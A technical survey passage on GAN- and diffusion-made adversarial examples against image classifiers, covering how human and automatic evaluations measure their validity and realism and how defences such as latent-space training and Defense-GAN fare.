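Suppose an attacker draws 10,000 images from an ordinary generator without searching for errors. The generator draws the wrong class in 100 of them, and the classifier reads those 100 correctly. It errs on 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 images. The classifier then disagrees with the source class on 199 images, but only 99 of these are errors by the classifier. This one experiment gives four different percentages:

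| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label validity of all images | 9,900 / 10,000 | 99% |
| Fooling rate | 199 / 10,000 | 2.0% |
| Label validity of images that fool the classifier | 99 / 199 | 49.7% |
| Verified success rate over all images | 99 / 10,000 | 1.0% |

Let $g$ be the share of images in which the generator draws the wrong class, and $e$ the classifier's error rate on the rest. If the classifier reads every wrongly drawn image correctly, the share of disagreements that are its own errors is

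$$\frac{e(1-g)}{g + e(1-g)}.$$

If the generator draws 1% of its images incorrectly, 83% of apparent successes are real classifier errors for a classifier that errs on 5% of well-drawn images, but only 9% are for one that errs on 0.1%. The generator's mistakes make up a larger share of apparent successes as the classifier improves, so human checks matter most in attacks on the strongest classifiers.

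This effect helps explain why label validity among misread images was only 66% before Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned their generator, compared with 80% afterwards. In targeted attacks, the average rose from 58% to 80%.

This increase could occur even if fine-tuning made the generator draw digits less reliably. Suppose 2% of images fool the classifier before fine-tuning and 80% do afterwards. These rates are invented, but Dunn and colleagues do report that misclassifications were far rarer before fine-tuning. Images that fool the classifier but don't show the source class would then rise more than twentyfold, from 0.7% of all images (34% of 2%) to 16% (20% of 80%). Label validity among the misread images would still improve, because the number that do show the source class would grow by an even larger factor.

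### Asking people which class they see

Song and colleagues took their majority votes from five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people for short online tasks. Each page showed ten images, with a row of buttons for the possible classes and an "N/A" button for images that did not look legitimate or did not belong to any class.

To test the procedure, they had workers label real MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. This shows that a majority vote of five workers is reliable for ordinary handwriting, though not necessarily for the borderline shapes that an attack may produce. Individual workers may have been wrong more often. If workers err independently, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time even if each worker mislabeled about 8% of the digits, and all five would be correct on only about two thirds of them.

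Dunn and colleagues collected 100 judgements for each combination of source and target class and do not mention taking a majority vote. If they counted each judgement separately, that could explain much of the gap between their 80% label validity and the 88.8% that Song and colleagues reported for the same network. For illustration, if 88.8% of images clearly show the source class and each worker errs 8% of the time, label validity measured from single judgements would be about 82%. The workers in the two studies also may not have been equally careful.

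Dunn and colleagues took several precautions against careless work:

- They admitted only workers with good track records.
- The instructions asked for particular answers to certain questions, to check that workers had read them. About 10% of the work failed this check.
- The labelling tasks included some images with known labels, which almost all workers labelled correctly.
- Workers had to spend a minimum time on each question.
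- If a worker left more than 1% of the questions in a task unanswered, the researchers discarded the whole task.

Brown and colleagues proposed the unanimity rule for a contest in which judges label each submitted picture as a bird, a bicycle or "ambiguous / not obvious". With five judges who each err 8% of the time, the rule would reject about a third of clear pictures. That would make it a poor way to measure a success rate, but it does little harm to an attacker in the contest, who can submit another picture after a rejection. One confident mistake is enough to break a defence, so the contest doesn't need to measure how often attacks succeed.

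Giving annotators a button for every class is impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021), five annotators instead viewed the original and altered photographs side by side and voted on whether the meaning had changed. This is quick, but seeing the original may help annotators recognise an object that would puzzle other viewers. The method also needs an original, so it doesn't work for images made from scratch.

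### Asking people to pick out the generated image

To measure realism, Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a random real one and asked workers which was synthetic. Workers who couldn't tell them apart would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on images from a 100-step PGD attack with a radius large enough to often fool the certified networks.

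Dunn and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs and another in which workers had to find one generated image among ten. In the ten-image test, workers could first study examples from the training data. Each correct answer earned a bonus that nearly doubled the pay for that image.

The two designs need a common scale, because guessing succeeds half the time with two images but only a tenth of the time with ten. Suppose workers recognise a share $s$ of the synthetic images for certain and guess among $m$ images otherwise. Their rate of correct answers is $p = s + (1-s)/m$, which gives

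$$s = \frac{mp - 1}{m - 1}.$$

| Images tested | Number shown | Picked out correctly | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search, Raghunathan and colleagues' network | 2 | 76.8% | 54% |
| PGD at radius 0.31, same network | 2 | 92.9% | 86% |
| Latent search, Wong and Kolter's network | 2 | 78.2% | 56% |
| PGD at radius 0.2, same network | 2 | 87.6% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned generator, Wong and Kolter's network | 2 | 76% | 52% |
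| Fine-tuned generator, Wong and Kolter's network | 10 | 50% | 44% |
| Generator before fine-tuning, misread images only | 10 | 47% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned generator, undefended network | 10 | 40% | 33% |

The 50% rate in the ten-image test is five times what guessing would give. With a rough correction for guessing, workers recognised about half of the GAN images made to attack the certified networks as synthetic, even though most of those images had the right label. The latent search and the fine-tuned generator gave similar results. The bonus may have made Dunn and colleagues' workers more careful. If so, Dunn and colleagues' images are somewhat more realistic than the comparison suggests.

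Fine-tuning made the images only slightly easier to spot. Workers spotted 47% of the misread images from the ordinary generator and 50% of those from the fine-tuned one, so most of the visible flaws came from the generator, not the attack. Song and colleagues do not report this baseline, so their test can't separate the effect of the latent search from the AC-GAN's own flaws.

Their comparison with PGD is also somewhat unfair because it matches success rates that measure different things. They raised the PGD radius until its success rates, 86.0% and 83.5%, were close to those of the latent search. But PGD's rate is the share of attacks that fool the classifier, while the latent search's rate is the share of images that fool it that people also label correctly. A PGD attacker who could also discard failures could use a smaller radius, keep the few images that worked and show workers less noisy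 images. The test shows that PGD images at these large radii look more artificial than the GAN's, but it does not compare the most realistic images that each method can produce.

### Why automatic scores do not establish the label

Researchers often replace these tests with automatic scores, which are cheaper. The Inception score, which rewards confident and varied labels, uses a trained classifier's probabilities. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities for one image and $p(y)$ their average over all generated images. The score is

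$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y))]\big).$$

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) uses a network's internal features instead. It summarises the features of the real images by their mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, does the same for the generated images, and calculates

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

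The formulas for Inception score and FID don't include the source class. Suppose a generator produces a perfect 9 when the attacker requests a 4, and vice versa. If the attacker requests the two digits equally often, both metrics are the same as if the generator had produced the right digits, but its label validity for those two classes is zero.

Calculating FID separately for each source class would reveal this swap, but each score would still be an average, so a few wrongly drawn digits among thousands would barely change it. A search for misclassified images tends to find those wrongly drawn digits.

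LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares two particular images. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, it is

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} d\big(\phi^l_{hw}(x),\, \phi^l_{hw}(x')\big).$$

Here $\phi^l_{hw}(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ of a trained network at position $(h, w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $d$ is straight-line distance. A low value means the network responds similarly to the two images. An image made from scratch has no original to compare it with. Even when an edited image is close to its original, that does not guarantee that it has the same label, since changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

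Wang and colleagues supported their claim of realism with sample pictures and t-SNE, a method that places images on a flat map so that similar ones are close together. They mapped 5,000 real images and 5,000 adversarial ones from each attack. AT-GAN's classes formed separate groups, as real digits do, while those of other attacks overlapped. The map is weak evidence of either realism or label validity, because a generator that drew each class in its own unnatural style would also produce separate groups. The PGD images overlapped on the map even though people can usually still read digits with PGD noise.

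Chen and colleagues' competition combined several of these measures. About one hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers. In the first two rounds, a program multiplied the fooling rate by two factors between 0 and 1, one based on FID and the other on LPIPS. The FID factor fell to zero at an FID of 200, and the LPIPS factor fell from 1 at a distance of 0.2 to zero at 0.7. The organizers included the LPIPS factor mainly to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online.

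People scored the final round. An image earned nothing if it failed to fool the classifier or if its meaning had changed. Otherwise it earned up to one point for quality, so the maximum for 5,000 images was 5,000. The winning team, AdvRandom, scored 2,210. Team GoodAdv came second with 2,114, although its automatic score in the second round was the fourth-best of the top five teams.

GoodAdv seems to have made up for lower image quality by fooling the classifier more often, although Chen and colleagues attribute its result to the visual quality of its images. In their paper, the average quality score per fooling image was 2.85 out of 5 for AdvRandom and 2.3 for GoodAdv. The final scores, which combine quality and fooling rate, imply that AdvRandom fooled the classifier about 78% of the time and GoodAdv about 92%. The combined score alone does not show this difference. The quality average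 also includes zeros for images whose meaning changed, so a low average could reflect wrong labels as well as poor pictures.

### The SCOOTER study

Fazlija and colleagues used SCOOTER to measure how modified the images from six attacks look to people. Three of the attacks change an image's colours, and three use diffusion models. The researchers recruited 346 participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies.

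The originals were 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single object that the attacked classifier identified correctly. The researchers removed photographs that already looked edited, such as those with watermarks or coloured borders. The classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so small pixel changes would seldom fool it.

Each participant saw images from only one attack, in the following procedure:

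1. The participant passes a colour-blindness test, because many of the attacks change colours.
2. The participant looks at six pairs of images and has to identify the modified one in at least five.
3. The participant rates 106 images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They comprise 50 real photographs, 50 adversarial images and six attention checks.
4. The researchers exclude anyone who fails two or more attention checks.

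Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether people rate adversarial images about as highly as real ones. The test starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than a chosen bound, and an attack passes only if the data rule out such a difference in both directions. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that the ratings are similar, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the study was too small.

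They set the bound at 0.2 rating points. To choose it, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied. The widest range was 0.748 to 1.114, around an overall mean of 0.921. A difference of less than 0.2 could therefore come from the choice of participants alone.

The last column of the results table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images and text, rated an adversarial image as modified.

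| Attack | Type | Fooling rate | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, real | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
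| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failure alone does not prove that people noticed a difference, but even the smallest gap was more than five times the bound. Natural Color Fool had the highest fooling rate and the most obvious changes. AdvPP was the least conspicuous but fooled the classifier on only 241 photographs. Newer and more complex methods did not always do better. For example, SemanticAdv, which only shifts an image's hue and saturation, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack.

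The gap between the real and adversarial ratings is more informative than the adversarial rating alone, because people judged images partly by comparison with the others they saw. Real photographs averaged 1.03 in the Natural Color Fool experiment but 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment. When the alterations were subtle, participants became more suspicious of real images and took longer over each decision.

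A seventh study, with 50 more sets of ratings, tested an attack related to the winning entry in Chen and colleagues' competition. The attack is designed to fool classifiers that the attacker cannot access. The gap was 1.01, the smallest of all, but the attack also failed the equivalence test and fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of photographs.

These results come from viewers who were looking for signs of editing. The study's advertisement asked, "How good are you at detecting modified images?" A person scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice less. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 29.

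Participants in SCOOTER rated how modified an image looked but were not asked what it showed, so the study did not measure label validity. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Some may no longer show the original class clearly, so ACA's 42.8% fooling rate may include images that are not adversarial examples.

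The study also did not test any GAN attack that makes images from scratch, so its results do not directly apply to the images made by Song, Dunn, Wang and their colleagues. But its rating procedure could be adapted to such images. Participants rated one image at a time without needing an original for comparison, so a researcher could mix generated digits with real ones and compare the average ratings.

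### Automatic substitutes for the human study

A full SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also tested cheaper substitutes. They gave GPT-4o a prompt based on the participants' instructions and had it rate every image separately, for less than $5 per attack. GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating and flagged at least 88% of the images from four attacks.

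GPT-4o did worst on the images that people also found hardest. It gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. A researcher could use GPT-4o to reject an attack with obvious flaws before paying participants, but an attack that passes still needs to be tested with people. Newer models may do better, but their ratings would also need to be compared with human ratings.

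Scores based on image features were even less reliable. Fazlija and colleagues calculated a Fréchet distance using the same formula as FID but features from a different network. It ranked Natural Color Fool best, at 147, and AdvPP worst, at 1,865, the reverse of the human result.

This comparison probably makes the score look weaker than it is. The calculation used all 2,966 real photographs but only the adversarial images that fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 241 for AdvPP. Fréchet distances calculated from small samples tend to be too high. The Natural Color Fool set also contained altered versions of nearly all the real photographs, which would lower its distance however strange the colours looked.

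A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing scores with human ratings image by image. It covered 15 measures of similarity to the original, including LPIPS, and none predicted human ratings well across all six attacks. The most consistent was TOPIQ, an automatic measure of image quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv.

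### What a sound evaluation would report

For an attack that makes images from scratch, readers need three counts: how many images or searches the attacker started, how many resulting images fooled the classifier, and how many of those images people recognized as the source class. Readers can use these counts to calculate every success rate discussed above. The same counts for random images from the generator would show how many errors the attacker could have collected without an attack.

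Studies should report results for each source class as well as the average. Song and colleagues' average of 86.6% for one certified network included a class in which people accepted fewer than half of the images. The number of votes for each label is also useful, because an image with three votes out of five is weaker evidence than one with five. Realism needs a separate test that includes real images and ordinary output from the same generator, so that readers can tell how much of the artificial look comes from the attack.

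The extra labelling would be modest. About 1,070 randomly chosen images are enough to estimate label validity to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, which means 5,350 judgements with five workers per image. To calculate a verified success rate, researchers need labels only for images that fooled the classifier, because the others have already failed. Song and colleagues collected about 100,000 judgements for their two certified networks alone. They did not report the number of failed searches, which would have required no human labels.

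## Defences against GAN-made examples

Dunn and colleagues tested the most direct defence, training the classifier on the attacker's own images. They trained one MNIST classifier against Song and colleagues' latent search, which leaves the generator's weights fixed, and the search soon stopped working. They trained another against their own attack, which fine-tunes the generator, and it still fooled the classifier after 30 rounds of training.

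### Training against a fixed and a fine-tuned generator

Both classifiers had the architecture of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Each round of training against the fine-tuned generator had three steps:

1. Take the same ordinary pretrained GAN and fine-tune it for 5,000 steps against the current classifier.
2. Generate 80,000 images, label them with their source classes and add them to the images from all earlier rounds.
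3. Train the classifier on the whole pool 30 times over.

In the early rounds, fine-tuning raised the fooling rate to more than 80%. Thirty rounds later, it still worked in much the same way. The GAN returned to its ordinary weights at the start of each round, so 5,000 steps were enough to find errors every time. These errors were probably new, because the classifier kept training on the images from every earlier round.

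The training against the latent search was much shorter and followed a different schedule:

| | Against the latent search | Against the fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images used | 19,200 (300 steps of 64) | 2.4 million after 30 rounds |
| When the attacker made them | Afresh at every training step | Once per round |
| What the attacker could change | The latent code | The generator's weights |

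The classifier that withstood its attacker was trained on less than 1% as many attack images as the one that did not, so a shortage of training does not explain the difference. The training schedule might explain part of it. Generating new attack images at every step, as Mądry and colleagues do when training against PGD, keeps the attacks matched to the classifier as it changes. In the other experiment, the classifier was trained only on attacks against its earlier versions, and each new generator then had 5,000 steps against a fixed classifier. Alternating updates to the generator and the classifier would have made the comparison fairer, but Dunn and colleagues did not try this.

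Dunn and colleagues' explanation is that a fixed generator can run out of images that fool the classifier. The set of images it can make never changes, so once the classifier classifies that whole set correctly, no latent code will fool it. The search follows the classifier's current gradients but is limited to that set. Fine-tuning changes the set, and Dunn and colleagues think that an unrestricted generator is unlikely to run out of new kinds of image.

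This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured fooling rates, and nobody checked what the later images showed. For this experiment, Dunn and colleagues also raised the attack rate, the probability that a training step rewards fooling the classifier, from 0.1 to 0.4. The higher rate could make the generator more likely to stop producing images of the source class.

Wrong labels would also damage the defence. Suppose 80% of the images fool the classifier and people would see the source class in 80% of those, the figure from the earlier test on Wong and Kolter's network. Then about 12,800 of the 80,000 images in each round would have the wrong label. This classifier trained until it was almost 100% accurate on its pool, so it would have learned the wrong labels along with the right ones. Some of the errors the next generator found may have come from the training itself.

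The success against the latent search is also narrow, showing only that a classifier can learn to handle one generator's images. An attacker could train a second AC-GAN from a different random start or on more data, and the experiment does not show whether the classifier would withstand attacks that use it.

### Training on a generator's latent space

A defender can avoid most of the labelling problem by starting from real training images, whose classes are known, and changing their latent codes only slightly. Researchers call this on-manifold adversarial training, where the "manifold" is the set of realistic images, which a generator approximates. If $z_n$ is the latent code of training image $n$ and $y_n$ its label, the defender solves

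$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L(\theta, G(z_n + \zeta), y_n).$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the change $\zeta$ applied to the latent code instead of the pixels. The limit $\eta$ is the most that any number in the code may change.

Stutz and colleagues used this training mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. In their cleanest test, they used a known formula to rotate, stretch and shift letters from 1,000 typefaces, so the true latent space was available. The training improved accuracy considerably on these letters, especially when training images were scarce. With learned generators, the gain was smaller on handwritten digits and nearly disappeared on pictures of clothing, which the generators reproduced less well. Adversarial rotations and shifts, which need no generator, restored the gain. Resistance to pixel attacks within a norm ball did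 not change.

Those results depended on having a separate generator for each class. When Stutz and colleagues trained a single generator on all classes, some of the altered images crossed into another class, even though the limit on the latent change had been cut from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on these images gave slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images than normal training did. Defenders therefore have the same label problem as attackers, because an altered image that has changed class but kept its old label teaches the classifier a mistake.

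In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues moved from digits to photographs. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes and replaced each photograph with the closest image the StyleGAN could make. Every image in the new dataset therefore had an exact latent code. They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on pixel attacks with a radius of 4 on the 0–255 scale, on latent attacks with a limit of 0.02, or on both. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent. The attacks in the last two columns used 50 steps, compared with five in training.

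| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Latent attacks | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Training on pixel attacks gave little protection against latent attacks, and vice versa. Training on both kept nearly all the resistance to pixel attacks and the higher accuracy on unaltered images, but lost some resistance to latent attacks. It also helped against changes not used in training. Under an attack that adds artificial fog, accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 19.8% after training on pixel attacks alone.

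The benefit seems to extend to the original photographs, on which the classifier trained on both attacks was 74.7% accurate and the ordinary one 67.2%. But this comparison overstates the benefit, because all the classifiers had trained on StyleGAN's versions of the photographs, and a classifier trained on real photographs would not score 67.2%.

Even with the best defence against latent attacks, the classifier mislabels more than 70% of images after changes of at most 0.02 to each number in the latent code. Lin and colleagues do not report having people check whether these images kept their class. Most probably did, because the changes were small, but the true error rate could be somewhat lower if some did not.

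Gowal and colleagues change only StyleGAN's finer styles to avoid altering the label. Their training method, AdvMix, searches for fine styles that make the classifier make mistakes. They tested it on classifiers that decide whether a person in a CelebA photograph is smiling. The attack in the last column started from ten random sets of fine styles for each face, twice as many as in training.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered faces | Accuracy under the fine-style attack |
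|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 18.6% |
| Random fine styles | 90.4% | 23.5% |
| Pixel attacks, radius 4/255 | 91.1% | 60.9% |
| AdvMix | 92.3% | 74.6% |

Random styles barely helped, so the benefit comes from searching for the styles that cause errors. Stutz and colleagues also found that random latent changes were not an effective substitute for adversarial ones. The search also showed that the ordinary classifier was more likely to predict a smile when the skin was brighter and the cheeks rosier. Gowal and colleagues suggest that such pictures look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often.

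Training on pixel attacks worked much better here than in Lin and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that fine styles mainly change colours, while Lin and colleagues' attack could change any feature that StyleGAN controls. The protection also varied between tasks. For the hardest of the four facial attributes, accuracy under attack was 0.2% after ordinary training, 9.7% after training on pixel attacks and 48.0% after training with AdvMix. Gowal and colleagues do not report how AdvMix performs against norm-bounded attacks, so their results don't show whether it would also need pixel training.

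In all three studies, the test attacker could search for new adversarial examples against the finished classifier, but had to start from a known image and use the defender's generator. The attacks by Song, Dunn and their colleagues have neither limit. Dunn and colleagues' experiment suggests that an attacker who fine-tuned the StyleGAN would find errors that this training had missed, though none of the three studies tested this.

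### Replacing the input with a GAN's version of it

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and clean up its input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on unaltered images. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence looks for the latent code whose image is closest to it:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2.$$

The classifier then labels $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The generator has learned to produce clean digits, not adversarial noise, so $G(z^*)$ should show the same digit without the noise. No formula gives $z^*$, so for each image the defence runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random codes, 2,000 steps in total, and keeps the best result.

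The defence looked strong in Samangouei and colleagues' tests. Under a white-box FGSM attack at radius 0.3, it raised one MNIST classifier's accuracy from 21.7% to 98.8%. They argued that white-box attacks would be difficult because the attacker has to pass gradients back through the whole search for $z^*$.

The black-box results cast doubt on the high white-box accuracy. When the attacker used a substitute network and knew nothing about the defence, the same defended classifier was only 91% to 93% accurate. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern. A white-box attacker can always run a black-box attack, so more knowledge should never make an attacker weaker. The high white-box figures must therefore be at least partly due to a poor attack.

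A more basic problem is that Defense-GAN may not correct images made by a GAN. If $x = G(z_0)$ for some code $z_0$, the closest image that the generator can make is $x$ itself, so a perfect search would return it unchanged and the classifier would make the same mistake. The attacker's generator will not be identical to the defender's, but if both learned from similar data, the defender's should be able to make a similar image. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) also says that such images may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no explicit perturbation to remove.

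In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difficulty by finding latent codes whose images looked almost the same as MNIST test digits but received a different label. This attack would reduce accuracy to zero if the defence's search were perfect, but the search often returned a slightly different image, which made the attack fail. They therefore built a second attack, which runs the real defence but substitutes a simpler function when it computes gradients. It succeeded 45% of the time.

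The remaining 55% gave defenders little assurance, because it came from the search failing to work as the defence intended. A revised version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) reports an attack that bypasses Defense-GAN completely by searching for pairs of adversarial images among the generator's outputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats Defense-GAN as broken by that work.

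Training with the same attack raised an MNIST classifier's accuracy to 96.26% under attacks within an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method. The test used norm-bounded attacks on real test digits, so it provides little evidence about robustness to images made from scratch.

Defense-GAN might work better against images from a fine-tuned generator, because these can lie outside the set that the defender's ordinary generator can make. Defense-GAN would replace each such image with a more typical digit, which could correct the classifier's answer or could turn an unusual 4 into an ordinary 9. The published attacks on Defense-GAN start from test digits rather than generated images, so they do not show which would happen.

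### Purification and detection

Defense-GAN is one of several methods that purify the input by trying to remove whatever an attacker has added. Another is PixelDefend, three of whose developers later worked on the latent search. It uses a different kind of generative model to find the most probable image within a small norm ball around the input. On CIFAR-10, its developers reported 46% accuracy against attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced this to 9% with an attack that accounted for the purification.

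PixelDefend should be even less suited to GAN-made images. A realistic generated image is already fairly probable under its image model, so the method has little to correct, and it can change the image only slightly.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. Unlike Defense-GAN, it does not aim to return the nearest image, so with enough noise it could alter the shape of a GAN-made digit and perhaps correct the classifier's error, but that much noise could also change which digit it is. An evaluation would need human labels for the images before and after purification, and an attacker who knows about the purifier.

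A defender can reject a suspicious image instead of repairing it. Samangouei and colleagues proposed using the reconstruction error $\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2$ to detect attacks. If the generator cannot reproduce an image closely, someone has probably tampered with it. This worked well against FGSM when the noise was strong and less well when it was faint. The test is misleading for GAN-made images because a generator can reproduce another generator's typical output more easily than an unusual real photograph, so the test is more likely to reject the photograph.

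Another proposed detection method, local intrinsic dimensionality, uses the distances between an input and its neighbours. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, it misses adversarial images that the classifier labels with high confidence, even when the attacker has not tried to evade it.

A detector trained to recognise generated images would at least target a property that all GAN-made examples share. Workers recognised roughly half of Song and colleagues' images as synthetic, so some have visible flaws. But a GAN's generator learns by fooling a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. An attacker with access to the detector could add its score to the generator's loss, so tests against an attacker who ignores the detector would overstate its value. A detector also rejects harmless generated images, which matters for a service whose users upload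 them.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues designed their 2018 contest to test defences against attackers with no such restrictions. Entrants would submit a classifier that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly, and it could abstain on the rest and on any image an attacker submitted. The option to abstain made the defender's task easier than in Dunn and colleagues' experiment, where the classifier had to name a digit every time. Entrants could use any mechanism for abstaining, including a detector of generated images.

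Attackers would receive the source code and the trained weights, and could submit any image on which the judges agreed. At least three judges would have to be certain that the image showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object had to fill at least half of the image, with no part cut off or hidden. Drawings, toys and sculptures did not count, but photorealistic renderings did, so a GAN-made image of a bird would have been valid if it looked like a photograph. In practice, these rules are closer to Song and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example than to Dunn and colleagues', which also accepts crude images.

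Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers, or the entrants themselves, offered a small reward for breaking it. The other half would pay for successful attacks. Brown and colleagues published the rules before the contest opened, while they were still asking for comments, so their paper reports no entries or winner. It also does not give the size of the prize.

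"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" describes a planned warm-up for its contest with three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. To show that passing a fixed test proves little, the paper presents a defence of a few lines of code that stops both pixel attacks without making the classifier better at telling birds from bicycles. The defence adds random noise to the input, which disrupts the attack that searches along the decision boundary. It also rounds the classifier's probabilities to 0 or 1, which hides the small changes that the other attack uses to estimate a gradient.

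## Diffusion models in place of GANs

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds a little random noise to a real image at each of $T$ steps until almost nothing else remains, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works back to a clean image $x_0$. Each step has the form

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, y) + \sigma_t\, \xi.$$

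The mean $\mu$ depends on the network's noise prediction for image $x_t$ and class $y$, $\xi$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets the size of that noise.

An AC-GAN turns a latent code into an image in one differentiable pass, so an attacker has to change the code and run the generator again. A diffusion model produces hundreds of intermediate images on the way to the final one, and an attacker can change each of them slightly to make the classifier more likely to err. Later steps smooth out much of the visible damage, but they can also undo the attack, so some diffusion attacks need strong changes that spoil the image.

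### AdvDiff step by step

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, built a close diffusion counterpart to Song and colleagues' attack. It makes images from scratch, leaves the model's weights unchanged and needs the attacked classifier's gradients:

1. Draw random noise $x_T$.
2. Predict the noise in the current image twice, with the source class $y$ and without any class, and combine the predictions as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. This exaggerates the effect of the class label.
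3. Use the combined prediction to take an ordinary denoising step to $x_{t-1}$.
4. Move the result towards the target class:
$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, \nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x_{t-1}).$$
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is clean, and keep it if $f$ reports the target class.
6. Add a multiple of the gradient at the finished image to the starting noise $x_T$, and run the process again, $N$ times in all.

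The formula in step 4 comes from Bayes' rule. For a single pixel, the ordinary step draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the log-probability of the target class has slope $g$ near $\mu$. Weighting the distribution by that probability gives

$$e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2 + g(x-\mu)} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-\mu-\sigma^2 g)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which is the same normal distribution shifted by $\sigma^2 g$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $g = 3$ and $s = 0.5$, the pixel moves by 0.015, or 15% of the step's own random variation.

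Other researchers had already used this formula to make diffusion models draw a chosen class. As in a latent search, pushing a 3 towards "8" could turn it into an 8, so AdvDiff relies on the class label in step 2 to prevent this. The timing of the pushes probably helps too. The classifier cannot classify very noisy images, and Dai and colleagues found that early pushes have little effect. They seem to push only in the last half of the process on MNIST and the last fifth on ImageNet, when the main shapes are probably settled.

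The argument for step 6 is weaker because it uses a linear approximation that is accurate only when $x_T$ and $x_0$ are close, but $x_T$ is almost pure noise and $x_0$ is a finished picture.

### Comparisons with GAN attacks

Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with a latent search similar to Song and colleagues'. The search used an AC-GAN for MNIST and BigGAN for ImageNet. The success rates in the table are fooling rates.

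| | GAN search | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary LeNet | 88.5% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained LeNet | 79.4% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with diffusion purification | 40.1% | 41.6% |
| ImageNet FID, before and after the attack | 19.3, 25.4 | 12.3, 16.2 |
| ImageNet Inception score, before and after | 250.3, 129.4 | 385.5, 343.8 |
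| ImageNet generation time | 11.2 s | 9.2 s |

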